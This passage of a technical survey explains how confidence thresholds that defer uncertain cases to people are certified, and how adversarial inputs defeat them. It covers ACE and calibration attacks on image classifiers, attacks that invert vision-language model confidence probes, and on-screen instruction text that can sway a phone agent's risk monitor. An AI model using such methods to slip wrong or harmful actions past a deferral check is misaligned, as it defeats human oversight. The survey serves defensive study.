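# Adversarial inputs that make a model confident when it should defer

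## How a confidence threshold is certified, and what an attacker can change

Many automated systems use a confidence gate, which accepts a model's answer when a confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise defers the case to a person. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lets a model score loan applications and leaves the hard ones to a banker.

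An adversarial input is one that somebody has prepared to make a model fail. With a gate in place, the attacker needs a wrong answer with a high score, because a wrong answer with a low score goes to the banker, who may well catch it.

Operators often attach a guarantee to the threshold, for instance that at most 1% of accepted answers are wrong. The mathematics behind such guarantees is sound, but it assumes that future cases resemble those the operator used to set the threshold, and an attacker has a strong incentive to break that assumption.

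### Selective classifiers and their risk

A selective classifier is a model paired with a rule that accepts its answer or abstains. Chow described a reject option for character recognition in 1957, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, carried the idea over to deep networks. Write $f$ for the model and $g$ for the rule, with $g(x)=1$ when the rule accepts the answer on case $x$ and $g(x)=0$ when it abstains. The acceptance rate is the share of cases the gate accepts, $\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)]$. The selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases:

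$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Here $y$ is the true answer, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

The usual confidence score is the softmax response, which is the largest of the positive numbers that a classifier's last layer assigns to the classes. These numbers sum to one. A gate only needs right answers to score higher than wrong ones most of the time, so the score doesn't have to be a probability, though people often read it as one.

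Raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rate and, if the score is useful, the selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against acceptance rate as the threshold changes. When Geifman and El-Yaniv accepted 60% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the softmax response gave a 10% error rate on the accepted images. Another score, which measures how much the output varies when parts of the network drop out at random, gave an error rate above 20% at the same acceptance rate.

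The operating point is the threshold an operator chooses, together with its acceptance rate and risk. The operator can set a tolerable risk and accept as many cases as that allows, or fix the acceptance rate and tolerate whatever risk results. The second approach doesn't guarantee any limit on errors. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, and all 18 take the second approach.

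In papers on selective classification, "coverage" means the acceptance rate (hence "risk-coverage curve"), but in papers on conformal prediction, discussed below, it means the probability that a set of answers contains the true one. A gate that accepts everything has 100% coverage in the first sense even if half its answers are wrong. Here, "acceptance rate" is used for the first meaning and "conformal coverage" for the second, except in the name of the curve.

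### Bounding the error among accepted answers

To set a threshold, an operator needs a calibration set of cases with known answers, held out from training. The error rate among the accepted calibration cases estimates the selective risk, but this estimate may be too low by chance. The procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv replaces it with an upper bound. The operator supplies a target risk $r^*$ and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, and the procedure runs as follows.

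1. Sort the $m$ calibration cases by confidence and take the score of the middle one as a trial threshold.
2. Count the accepted cases, $n$, and the errors among them, $e$.
3. Find the error rate $b$ at which $e$ or fewer errors in $n$ cases would have probability only $\delta/k$, where $k=\lceil \log_2 m\rceil$ is the number of thresholds the search will try:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{k}$$

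4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, loosen the threshold; otherwise tighten it. Repeat $k$ times, halving the range each time.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the true selective risk is at most the final bound $b$. When the search reaches its target, this means the risk is at most $r^*$. If the confidence score ranks cases badly, $b$ can end up far from the target, but the operator will see the gap.

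The bounds are tight in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target of 1% risk with $\delta=0.001$ and used about 5,000 calibration cases. The resulting gate accepted 78.6% of fresh test images, and the model was wrong on 0.92% of those, against a bound of 0.99%. On ImageNet, with a 2% target, the gate accepted 26% of images. It accepted 59% when an answer counted as right if the true label was among the model's five best guesses.

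The need for similar cases comes from step 3. The binomial formula treats every accepted calibration case as an independent draw with the same probability $R$ of being wrong, and the theorem bounds that $R$. The bound applies to future cases only if they come from the same population. If someone starts submitting cases from elsewhere, the bound still holds for the old population but not necessarily for the new cases.

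The same method works for language models. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, score each answer by how much its meaning varies over ten samples, and choose a threshold with the same kind of binomial bound. On a commonsense quiz with a target error rate of 5%, Qwen2.5-14B answered 66% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong, compared with 16.8% if it had answered every question. For the weaker Vicuna-13B, the method found a threshold in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and the test error in those 14 averaged 5.5%, above the target. This doesn't violate the theorem's guarantee, because a split with no threshold counts as a success.

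Dong and Shinnou state their assumption as exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and future cases would not change their joint distribution. Their proof uses independent draws, which is a stronger requirement. The difference matters because exchangeability alone cannot support a guarantee that holds with high probability over the calibration set, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). It does support guarantees on average.

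### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers instead of a single one. If the data are exchangeable, the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability. The common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data. It needs a nonconformity score, a number that is high when an answer fits a case badly. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the answer's softmax output as the score.

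The operator computes the score of the true answer on each of $n$ calibration cases and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of misses. With 999 scores and $\alpha=0.1$, that is the 900th smallest. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

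Setting the threshold at the 900th-lowest of the 999 calibration scores gives 90% coverage. With the new case's true-answer score included, there are 1,000 scores. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it falls among the lowest 900 with probability 0.9 (setting ties aside), and the true answer is then in the set. This holds however poor the model is. Even if the scores were pure noise, the sets would contain the true answer 90% of the time, though they would be large and useless. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, and an attacker who can raise the true answer's score on the new case, by making the model doubt that answer, can control its rank.

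The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage from a particular set of 999 cases varies around 90% with a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to replace this average guarantee with one that holds with high probability over calibration sets, by running the method at a slightly smaller $\alpha$.

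A system can act when the conformal set holds exactly one answer and defer otherwise, but the conformal guarantee does not carry over to the accepted cases. If half of all sets hold a single answer, the 10% of sets that miss the correct answer could all be in that half, and one accepted answer in five would be wrong. Dong and Shinnou therefore calibrate the error among accepted answers directly.

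### Conformal risk control

Not all mistakes cost the same. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal argument from misses to any loss that meets two main conditions: it never exceeds some maximum $B$, and it never grows when the system becomes more cautious. Let $\lambda$ measure caution, for a gate simply the confidence an answer must reach, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration case $i$. The method picks the least cautious setting that satisfies the inequality

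$$\hat\lambda=\inf\left\{\lambda:\ \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\},\qquad \hat R_n(\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)$$

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$, provided that the most cautious setting always meets the target. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to the split conformal threshold. In a test on medical images with 1,000 calibration cases and $\alpha=0.1$, the average share of polyp pixels that the sets missed was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits.

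For a gate, the loss can be the harm a wrong answer would do if the gate accepted it, and zero if the gate deferred. The calibration set must be large when rare errors can do severe harm. With 999 calibration cases and $\alpha=0.01$, the gate may accept up to nine harmful cases in the calibration set if each has a loss of 1. If the worst harm has a loss of 10, so that $B=10$, the second term of the formula alone equals $\alpha$, and the gate may accept none.

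The proof imagines adding the unseen case to the $n$ calibration cases and choosing the least cautious threshold whose average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$. Given this full set, exchangeability makes the unseen case equally likely to be any of its members, so its expected loss equals the average. In practice, the unseen case's loss is unknown, so the method assumes it is the maximum, $B$, which makes the actual threshold at least as cautious as the imagined one. If an attacker chose or altered the unseen case, it is no longer a random member of the set, and the proof no longer applies. The model must also stay the same throughout, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states explicitly.

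Selective risk is not a loss of this kind. It is a ratio, and a stricter gate may discard more right answers than wrong ones and push the ratio up. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise as the gate gets stricter, their method can miss its target by almost any amount up to the maximum loss. Designers of gates therefore tend to bound a slightly different quantity, which is easy to mistake for selective risk. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to an agent that operates a phone. A second model scores the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke, and the agent executes the action only if the score is low enough. The loss is 1 when an action is both harmful and executed. The paper describes a setting of $\alpha=0.01$ as ensuring that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, but the formula bounds harm per proposed action. If the agent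 executes 40% of its proposals, up to 2.5% of the executed actions could be harmful and the guarantee would still hold.

### Averages and individual cases

All of these guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over cases but not necessarily for each case or subgroup. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions can have 95% conformal coverage over all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients is high enough to bring the average to 95%. A conditional guarantee would require 95% coverage at each value of the patient's features.

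No useful method can give such a conditional guarantee for continuous features without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues credit the exact result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). For any input $x$ and any answer $y$, there is a second distribution that matches the real one except that, with some tiny probability, it returns $(x,y)$. Under this second distribution $y$ is the right answer at $x$, so a method with a 95% conditional guarantee must include $y$ there at least 95% of the time. But if the tiny probability is small enough, calibration data from the two distributions will almost always look the same, so the method must include $y$ at $x$ under the real distribution as well. Because this holds for every $x$ and $y$, the method is no more informative than one that lists every possible answer 95% of the time and nothing otherwise.

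Barber and colleagues' own result is that a natural weaker requirement fails too. Suppose we require 95% coverage only within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude solution is to require 99.5% coverage overall, since even if all the misses fell into one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. Their theorem shows that no method can do meaningfully better than this kind of solution.

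If the groups are few and the operator names them in advance, each group can have its own threshold, set from its own calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage then holds within each group, which would solve the problem for the patients under 25. But the guarantee is still an average within each group, and photographs or paragraphs of text do not fall into a short list of groups that anyone could write in advance.

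Average performance may be good enough for ordinary use, but an attacker can look for inputs on which the system does worse than its average and submit those.

### What an attacker can do

An attacker can alter a case, choose which cases to submit, or alter the context in which the model scores them. Each makes future cases unlike the calibration cases, and the three call for different defences.

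Researchers have studied altering a case more than any other attack. To prove anything about it, they assume a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker can make to an input. For images, a common budget lets each pixel's value change by at most some small $\varepsilon$. The budget is the defender's guess about the attacker, and a certificate that holds within it doesn't cover larger changes.

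Given a budget for the attacker's changes, risk control can in principle account for them. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each calibration loss with the worst loss that any permitted change could cause, and the same formula then bounds the expected worst loss on the next case. That worst loss is hard to compute for a neural network because there are too many permitted changes to try. Practical methods instead compute a provable upper limit on it, for example through randomized smoothing, which averages the model's output over random noise so that the average changes slowly as the input changes. The guarantee still requires the cases to be exchangeable before the attacker alters them.

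The effect of an attack on a confidence threshold also depends on whether the attack targets the answer or the confidence score. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, for image classifiers trained on attacked examples. For the standard training method, the area is 3.40 on clean images and 15.44 on attacked ones. The increase reflects a drop in accuracy from 85.1% to 51.6%. With that many errors, even a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones would leave an area of about 14.2. The ranking was better under attack, with a right answer outscoring a wrong one about 97% of the time, compared with 87% on clean images. The attack targeted the answers, and those it made wrong mostly received low scores, so these figures are weak evidence about attacks that target the score.

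A perturbation budget does not limit an attacker who only chooses cases, because choosing them requires no alteration. The attacker looks for ordinary inputs on which the model is confident and wrong, and submits those. At the clinic, sending in only patients under 25 would be enough. Statisticians can correct for a changed population by weighting each calibration case by how much more or less often its kind will turn up in future, but they need those ratios or a good estimate of them. An attacker does not supply the ratios and can change them at will, and no finite ratio exists for inputs that the calibration population never produces.

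The context is everything else that reaches the model when it scores a case. In the phone agent of Feng and colleagues, the risk score depends on the user's goal, the current screen, the history and the proposed action. A notification or web page can display text that reads like an instruction, and this may shift the score even though the user's request and the proposed tap are the same. Feng and colleagues freeze the user's goal at the start and treat on-screen text as untrusted evidence. This protects the goal, but the screen still feeds into the score, so anyone who can write on the screen still has some influence over the gate.

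### A worked example

Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases. The gate accepts 8,000 of them, and 80 of the accepted answers are wrong, so the selective risk is 1%. It defers the other 2,000, and the model would have answered 600 of those incorrectly. An attacker then raises the confidence scores on 300 of those 600 just past the threshold and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
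| Accepted cases | 8,000 | 8,300 |
| Wrong answers among them | 80 | 380 |
| Selective risk | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 83% |
| Accepted errors per case submitted | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Wrong answers by the model, accepted or not | 680 | 680 |

If calibration had produced the same counts as the first column, the binomial bound at this threshold, with $\delta=0.001$, would have been about 1.4%. The risk after the attack is more than three times that. Sampling error does not explain the gap, and a larger calibration set would have moved the bound closer to 1% without making the attack harder.

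The loss per submitted case rises by three percentage points, which is the most it can rise when the attacker changes 3% of the cases and each case's loss lies between 0 and 1. An operator who could cap the share of hostile cases would therefore still have a guarantee, though a weak one. With a target of 1% and a hostile share of 3%, it would allow a loss of up to 4%. If every case may be hostile, the operator has no guarantee.

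Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack, because the model gives the same 680 wrong answers before and after. However, the attack causes 300 more cases to be accepted. With 10,000 independent cases, chance alone would shift the number accepted by about 40 either way, so an operator who kept count and had reason to expect a steady 80% acceptance rate would notice the increase. Where the mix of cases drifts from week to week, an increase of three percentage points could easily be mistaken for drift, and a patient attacker can spread the 300 over a longer period.

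## Image classifiers: changing the confidence without changing the answer

In the worked example, an attacker raised the scores of wrong answers without changing any answer. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that small changes to an image's pixels can do this to real classifiers. Their attack, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), also lowers the scores of right answers, so wrong answers rank above right ones.

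### How ACE works

The softmax response roughly reflects how far an image lies from the decision boundary, where the model would switch to another label. ACE moves an image towards the boundary if the model's label is right and away from it if the label is wrong. If the move changes the label, ACE halves the step and tries again. After 15 failed attempts it leaves the image unchanged, so every label stays the same.

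An ordinary adversarial attack fails unless it changes the image enough to cross the decision boundary. ACE can make a smaller change, because it does damage as soon as one wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than one right answer. Even when an ordinary attack succeeds, the image may land just past the boundary, where confidence is low and a gate would defer.

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of an attacker who wants a lender to approve loans that will default. As in the worked example, checking accuracy would not expose the attack, but checking the acceptance rate might. The model labels most images correctly, so attacking every image lowers most confidence scores, and a gate with a fixed threshold should then accept fewer cases. An attacker could avoid this drop by altering only the images the model mislabels.

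### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet images. In their white-box tests, the attacker can see the model's internals. In the black-box tests, the attacker can only get labels from the model, and computes the changes to each image using a substitute made of ten ResNet50 networks.

The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, for a budget of 0.005 with pixel values from 0 to 1. The area is the average selective risk over all thresholds, so 69.9 means about 7%. The last column gives the area for an uninformative score, which equals the model's overall error rate.

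| Model | Accuracy, before and after | No attack | Black-box | White-box | Uninformative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 436.9 | 555.4 | 239.9 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 185.1 | 553.3 | 223.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 236.9 | 624.8 | 281.5 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 209.8 | 521.6 | 228.5 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 207.8 | 572.3 | 265.2 |

In the white-box tests, accepting answers at random was much safer than using the confidence score. The same was true of ResNet50 in the black-box test, which was the easiest case because the substitute model had the same architecture. For the other four models, the black-box attack roughly tripled the area, but the score was still better than random. At a budget of 0.05, the scores for all five models were worse than random.

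The white-box result for EfficientNetB0, an area of 553.3, is close to the worst possible. The model gets 22.33% of the images wrong, and the area would be about 558 if it were more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. The measured area means that roughly 90% or more of the most confident fifth of its answers were wrong.

Even a white-box budget of 0.0005 raised EfficientNetB0's area to 291.5. That result may matter less in practice, because saving the image as an ordinary file would round the change away. Such files store 256 levels of brightness, and 0.0005 is about an eighth of the step between two levels. A budget of 0.005 is slightly more than one step, so an attacker who has to submit an ordinary file could still use it.

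A larger budget did not always do more harm. When the gate accepted more than 60% of images, VGG16 had a higher selective risk with a budget of 0.005 than with one of 0.05. ACE takes a single step in a direction calculated from the original image, and a long step may overshoot. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest taking several short steps instead, so their figures probably understate what a more careful attacker could do.

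### A model trained to abstain

SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, learns during training when to abstain. One part of the network gives the answer, and another, the selector, accepts or rejects it. The designer chooses an acceptance rate, and training minimizes the selective risk at that rate.

Galil and El-Yaniv ran a white-box attack with a budget of 0.005 on two versions of a selective classifier on CIFAR-10. The attack did not change accuracy, and they held the acceptance rate at its original value. Selective risk, the error rate on accepted images, rose from 0.67% to 8.29% for the version built on VGG16, which accepted 77.8% of images. It rose from 0.12% to 7.96% for the version built on ResNet18, which accepted 64.8%.

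The VGG16 version gets 6.46% of all images wrong. The gate accepted 77.8% of the images, and the model got 8.29% of those wrong, which is 6.45% of all images. The gate therefore accepted nearly every mistake the model made. The same calculation gives the same result for ResNet18.

These figures come from attacks on the softmax response, which the gate does not use. Attacking the selector directly did slightly less damage, with a selective risk of 7.72% for the VGG16 version, so keeping the acceptance score separate from the softmax response gave no protection here.

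### What helped

Deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, reduced the damage. In the black-box test at 0.005, a single ResNet50 had an area of 436.9. An ensemble of five ResNet50 networks had an area of 279.1 when the attacker's substitute also consisted of ResNet50 networks, and 182.1 when it consisted of other architectures.

In the white-box tests, the ensemble's benefit mostly disappeared as the budget grew. At a budget of 0.0005, the area was 269 for one network and 133.7 for an ensemble of ten. At 0.005, the areas were 555.4 and 510.5. An ensemble makes a small attack less effective, but an attacker who can see all the networks and make slightly larger changes can still reverse the ranking.

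Random dropout, which runs the same network several times with parts switched off, helped less. In the black-box test at 0.005, it lowered MobileNetV2's area from 236.9 to 212.6. Thirty runs protected the model no better than ten.

### Attacking without the true labels

ACE's main limitation is that the attacker must know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels. Someone attacking the lender might instead raise the confidence of every approval, whether or not it is right. And people who submit their own cases often know the right answer already, as a fraudulent applicant does.

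An attacker without labels can raise the confidence score of every answer. If the gate then accepts every answer, its selective risk equals the model's overall error rate, which is 24% for ResNet50 on ImageNet. To push the risk higher, the attacker generally needs some idea of which answers are wrong.

An attacker also needs no labels when the image belongs to none of the model's classes, because every answer is wrong and the gate should always defer. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) showed photographs of digits to models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains only objects and animals. Their white-box attack raises the model's confidence in whatever label it first chose. It succeeded against four methods of estimating uncertainty, including deep ensembles, and also fooled adversarially trained models.

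### Calibration attacks

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies four ways to distort a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. The attacker can lower every confidence score, raise every score, give each image a random target score, or, as ACE does, raise confidence in wrong answers and lower it in right ones. Only the last method needs the true labels.

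They measured the damage as calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the ACE-like attack increased the calibration error from 5.2% to 60.6%. The attack used an average of about 73 queries per image and had no access to the model's internals. With random targets, the calibration error was 55.8%.

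However, a lower calibration error does not always make a gate safer. A vision transformer, a newer type of image model, was right 93.5% of the time but had an average confidence of 88.2%. The attack raised its average confidence to 97.4%, which reduced its calibration error from 6.4% to 4.3%, even though more wrong answers could now pass a fixed threshold. The same attack raised the ResNet-50's average confidence to 99.6%. At that average, at least 92% of its answers must have scored 95% or higher, so a gate with a 95% threshold would accept them, although about 12% of all its answers were wrong.

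An attacker who wants a bad case accepted needs to raise the model's confidence, which took more queries than lowering it. For images on which the ResNet-50 was about 90% confident, lowering the score by ten points took 8.5 queries on average and raising it by ten took 36.5. For the vision transformer, the figures were 20 and 884. Limiting the number of queries would therefore make the more dangerous attack harder, at least when the attacker has no good substitute model.

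Detectors built for ordinary adversarial examples often missed these attacks. One detector, SpectralDefense, perfectly separated ordinary black-box attacks on CIFAR-100 from clean images. But it scored only 52.3, where 50 is chance, against the black-box attack that raises confidence, and 94.2 against the white-box version.

Compression scaling, the best of Obadinma and colleagues' own defences, moves low scores into a higher and narrower range. It cut the ResNet-50's calibration error under the ACE-like attack to 21.8%. But it appears to keep the scores in the same order. If so, a gate that accepts a fixed share of cases would still accept the same wrong answers.

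### Does adversarial training help?

In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked images paired with their correct labels. Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that this gave no significant protection against ACE, but they tested only one such model, an EfficientNetB0 trained with a method called AdvProp. In the white-box test, it did better than the normally trained network against small changes (0.0005), with an area of 144.7, about half the normal network's. Against larger changes (0.005), it did slightly worse, with an area of 569.9 compared with 553.3.

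They suggested that training on ACE's own examples might work better. Obadinma and colleagues tried something similar with a ResNet-50, and it did worse than ordinary adversarial training on all three of their datasets. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error under attack was 50.4% with the specialized training and 43.1% with ordinary training. Ordinary adversarial training also reduced the model's accuracy from about 88% to 79%.

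Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, are more optimistic. They measure the range of uncertainty an attacker can produce within a given budget, and argue that adversarial training narrows it. Their theory covers a problem with two classes. If the true probability of one class is $z$, a model with ordinary training ideally learns to output $z$. If an attacker can shift the output by $\beta$, adversarial training leads instead to

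$$p = z-\beta(2z-1)$$

which is closer to one half. With $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the model outputs 0.82. An attacker who wants a particular high score then has further to go.

This argument is weaker for a gate than it appears, because the operator sets the threshold using the same model's scores. If adversarial training lowers all the scores, it lowers the threshold too. The gate is safer only if training reduces how far an attacker can move the scores of wrong answers relative to those of right ones, and a lower starting score doesn't establish that. Ledda and colleagues also attacked 23 adversarially trained models, both raising and lowering confidence, and concluded that such training makes confidence harder to manipulate. They used budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, both well above 0.005.

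### Training for selective risk under attack

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) proposes evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which aims to reduce the selective risk on attacked images at a chosen acceptance rate. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding one to each amount gives the values $\alpha_c$, and the probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of these values over all classes. With ten classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of 10%, and 90 units of evidence for "cat" alone raise its probability to 91%. The gate accepts an answer when the probabilities are concentrated enough on a few classes.

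Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+w\,D(\log\alpha,\ \log\alpha')$$

The first term rewards right answers on clean images and penalizes evidence for wrong classes. In the second, $\alpha'$ comes from an attacked copy of the image, $D$ measures how far the attack has moved the evidence, and $w$ is the term's weight. During training, the attack searches for the change within the budget that makes $D$ largest. If the logarithms barely move, neither the label nor the confidence can change much. Training encourages small movements but gives no proven limit on them for any new image.

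The table compares three methods on CIFAR-10 with basic image augmentation. IKL-AT, from 2024, trains a model to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images. The area here is the percentage of submitted cases that are accepted but answered wrongly, averaged over thresholds, so lower is better. The last column is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Area, attacked | Ranking, attacked |
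|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.32 | 97.5% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.27 | 93.2% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.70 | 97.0% |

IKL-AT gets slightly more attacked images right than EV-AT, but it ranks its answers worse. EV-AT's advantage over standard adversarial training comes from accuracy, since its ranking under attack is slightly worse. EV-AT's gains are also smaller on harder datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet with one type of augmentation, its area under attack was 33.23, only slightly lower than IKL-AT's 33.86. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, EV-AT did worse than IKL-AT, at 26.34 against 24.57.

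The evaluation did not include an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs attacks against it. The listed test attacks are AutoAttack and two versions of projected gradient descent, all of which try to change the label. An adaptive attacker would instead take images that EV-AT already gets wrong and raise the model's confidence in those wrong answers, as ACE does.

Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether EV-AT's special training attack is useful. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary attack on the label, the area averaged over clean and attacked images improved from 6.67 to 6.38, while accuracy fell by a quarter of a percentage point. Training with the special attack might still protect the confidence score better, but the researchers did not measure that.

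## A vision-language model whose confidence check becomes worse than none

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. An operator can put a confidence gate behind it, as with an image classifier, but has more ways to measure confidence. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words or from the activity inside the network as it answers. ACE changed a classifier's confidence without changing its label. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) set the attacker the harder task of changing the confidence while keeping the whole written answer identical, byte for byte.

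### The experiment

They attacked four open-weight models: InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B. These are small by current standards, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Two of the three benchmarks, GQA and VQAv2, contain varied questions about photographs. The third, POPE, contains yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. According to *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), these questions can name absent objects that often appear alongside the ones shown, which makes a model more likely to say yes.

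Each of the 12 model-benchmark pairs had 1,000 questions, 500 that the model answered correctly and 500 that it got wrong. The models normally answer 70% to 90% of the questions in these benchmarks correctly, so the test pools contain far more errors than ordinary use would.

The researchers tested seven confidence measures. One is the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. The other six are probes, small networks trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. P(IK) reads that activity at the end of the question, and SAPLMA reads it at the last word of the answer. Two versions of CCPS measure how the activity responds to small disturbances. FULL uses the model's whole internal state, and COUPLED uses only the eight directions within it most closely tied to the choice of words.

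The attacker could see the model's internals and change each pixel by at most 8/255, about six times the limit of 0.005 in the main ACE tests. For each image, the attack searched for a change that lowered the model's confidence in a right answer or raised it in a wrong one, and discarded any change that altered the answer. When the models ran again on the altered images, 11,959 of the 12,000 answers were identical, and the researchers dropped the other 41. By one standard measure of visual similarity, the changes were about as large as those made by cropping two pixels off an image and resizing it. In a minority of images, a person looking closely could see the changes.

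### The ranking turns upside down

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_+$ right answers scoring $v_i$ and $n_-$ wrong answers scoring $v_j$,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[v_i>v_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[v_i=v_j]\right)$$

AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for a useless one, and 0 when every wrong answer ranks above every correct one. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on the share of wrong answers, so the pools in which half the answers are wrong do not distort it.

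In the main test, the attacker knows which answers are right. Testing seven measures in each of 12 pairings gives 84 profiles. AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 on clean images, but under attack it fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 profiles. For six of the seven measures, AUROC under attack never rose above about 0.10.

The exception was COUPLED with Molmo on POPE, at 0.520, and its 95% interval still includes chance. COUPLED reads the directions that decide which words the model writes, and an attacker cannot move far along those without changing the answer. That may explain the exception, but it gave much less protection in the other 11 pairings, where COUPLED fell to between 0.002 and 0.336.

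An operator cannot fix the gate by reversing the score, because they cannot tell which images somebody has altered. Reversing a score with an AUROC near zero would make it very useful on altered images, but it would ruin the gate on ordinary ones.

A confidence measure partly detects which answers tend to be right, since "no" may be right more often than "yes" on a given benchmark. To control for this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with identical wording. On clean images, the average AUROC for these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.81, depending on the measure, so the measures carry information beyond the wording. Under attack, the averages fell to between 0.07 and 0.25.

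An attack can leave the model's answer unchanged while giving the alternatives quite different probabilities. In a stricter test, the researchers also limited how far the probabilities of all possible next words could move, to a divergence of 0.2 nats. SAPLMA still fell below chance in all 12 pairings, and on average 62% of the original drop in AUROC remained. With a limit of 0.05 nats, 36% remained, and only four pairings, three of them Gemma's, stayed below chance.

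The Gemma results are the clearest evidence that the confidence score can change independently of the answers. Under the 0.2 limit, Gemma's sampled answers on altered images differed from its answers on clean images no more than two batches of clean-image answers differed from each other. Yet 83% to 93% of the drop in AUROC remained.

### An attacker who has to guess

The researchers also tested P(IK) and SAPLMA against an attacker who does not know which answers are right. This attacker uses the model's confidence on the clean image to decide which scores to change, lowering high ones and raising low ones. The AUROC fell below chance in all 24 tests, to between 0.262 and 0.461.

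This attacker can use the confidence score to guess the missing labels, and so can do more than raise every score. The guesses are more accurate when the score works better on clean images. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 would give an AUROC of 0.2. The attack came fairly close to this for P(IK) with InternVL on POPE, where the AUROC fell from 0.804 to 0.262. With Gemma on VQAv2, it fell from 0.705 to only 0.461.

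The attacker would need separate clean data to decide which scores count as high. No such data was available for the other five measures, so there is no evidence about how they would perform against an attacker who has to guess.

### How a gate can be worse than no gate

To test how this affects decisions, the researchers built a gate on FULL and set its threshold to accept 10% of the wrong answers on clean images. This false-accept rate is measured as a share of wrong answers, unlike selective risk, which is a share of accepted answers. They then tried two attacks without changing the threshold. The transferred attack used images altered to distort a different measure, the same model's word probabilities. The direct attack targeted the gate's own score.

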